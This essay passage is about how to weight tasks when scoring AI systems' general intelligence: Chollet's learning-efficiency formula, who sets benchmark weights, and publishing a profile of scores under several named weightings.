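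Chollet's formula also shows that a measure can use value-based weights without becoming a measure of usefulness. Suppose a developer sells the clinic a system that interprets perfectly from the first day. The system would be extremely useful, but it would score very low for interpreting because its priors would already contain the solution, leaving it almost nothing to generalize. The clinic's values determine which kinds of learning count, but the formula still measures learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is one sign of it.

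### Changing tastes and unequal power

Value-based weights also change when people's tastes do. If the clinic's staff came to care more about software and cut the value of interpreting from 0.8 to 0.4, B would score higher than A even though neither system had changed. Anyone looking only at the scores might think B had improved.

Statisticians have a similar problem with price indexes, because households change what they buy. They revise the basket of goods periodically, and compare prices over a given period using the same basket. Benchmark designers could likewise date each set of weights and rescore old systems whenever the weights changed. If the designers had kept the results for every task, readers could then separate changes in the machines from changes in what people value. Rescoring would not cover tasks that nobody had thought of when the older systems were running.

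A harder problem is that a measure can influence the values it is supposed to reflect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on how common standards, such as grain grades and university rankings, become part of how organisations work until people take them for granted. If AI companies spend years trying to raise a score, the public may come to think of intelligence as whatever the score measures.

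The most serious practical objection is that powerful people will set the weights. A company can pay for a consultation, choose the participants and write the list of options. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that consultations can become box-ticking exercises, and that special interests can take them over to make a decision look legitimate. They offer no simple fix. Paying participants and restraining those who dominate a meeting probably helped at Turn2us, but an AI company usually has a reason to want a particular answer, and the charity had no obvious one.

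AI developers and testing firms already set most benchmark weights and can change them without asking the people who will work with the systems. Refusing to consult anyone would leave that power with them. A flawed consultation might still be an improvement if outsiders could see who took part and recalculate the scores with other weights. Otherwise, it might be worse than none, because it would make one company's preferences look like the public's.

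### Publishing a profile

A more modest approach is for a testing organisation to publish each system's result on every kind of task and its overall score under several named weightings. It would not have to find one correct set of weights. For systems A and B, it would publish their learning efficiency at each task and their scores under the clinic's values, the firm's values and equal values. It could add that A leads only when interpreting gets more than half of the total value. A third group could then apply its own values, and Arrow's theorem would not be an obstacle because nobody would have to combine the groups' rankings into one.

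Recent benchmark studies suggest that a profile would keep information that a single number loses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed the results of 16 AI configurations, each a model plus the software that runs it, on 5,896 tasks. A single dimension explained 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks but only 32.0% of the variation across individual tasks. Some of this gap is probably noise, since luck affects the result of a single task more than it affects an average. But the gap is consistent with another study. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini) found that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, a test of exam knowledge.

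Profiles need careful reading too. *Position* (2026), which examines claims that a model is the best available, warns that a model may have a low win rate across a benchmark's tasks either because it is weak or because the tasks conflict. Readers can't tell which from the win rate alone.

Someone also has to choose which weightings appear in the profile, and companies will advertise whichever one suits them. An organisation could limit this problem by fixing the list of weightings before testing begins and letting groups such as nurses, teachers and small businesses propose their own. Alexandrova's rules would apply to the list as well. If software companies proposed every weighting on it, agreement among the weightings would show very little.

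A profile works best for people who can each make their own decisions. The clinic can buy A and the firm can buy B without agreeing on which is more intelligent. But a legislature that wanted to regulate every system above a certain level of general intelligence would need one threshold for everyone. It could instead set separate limits for particular abilities, such as writing malicious software. To use a single overall score, it would have to choose one set of weights and defend it to people who wanted another.
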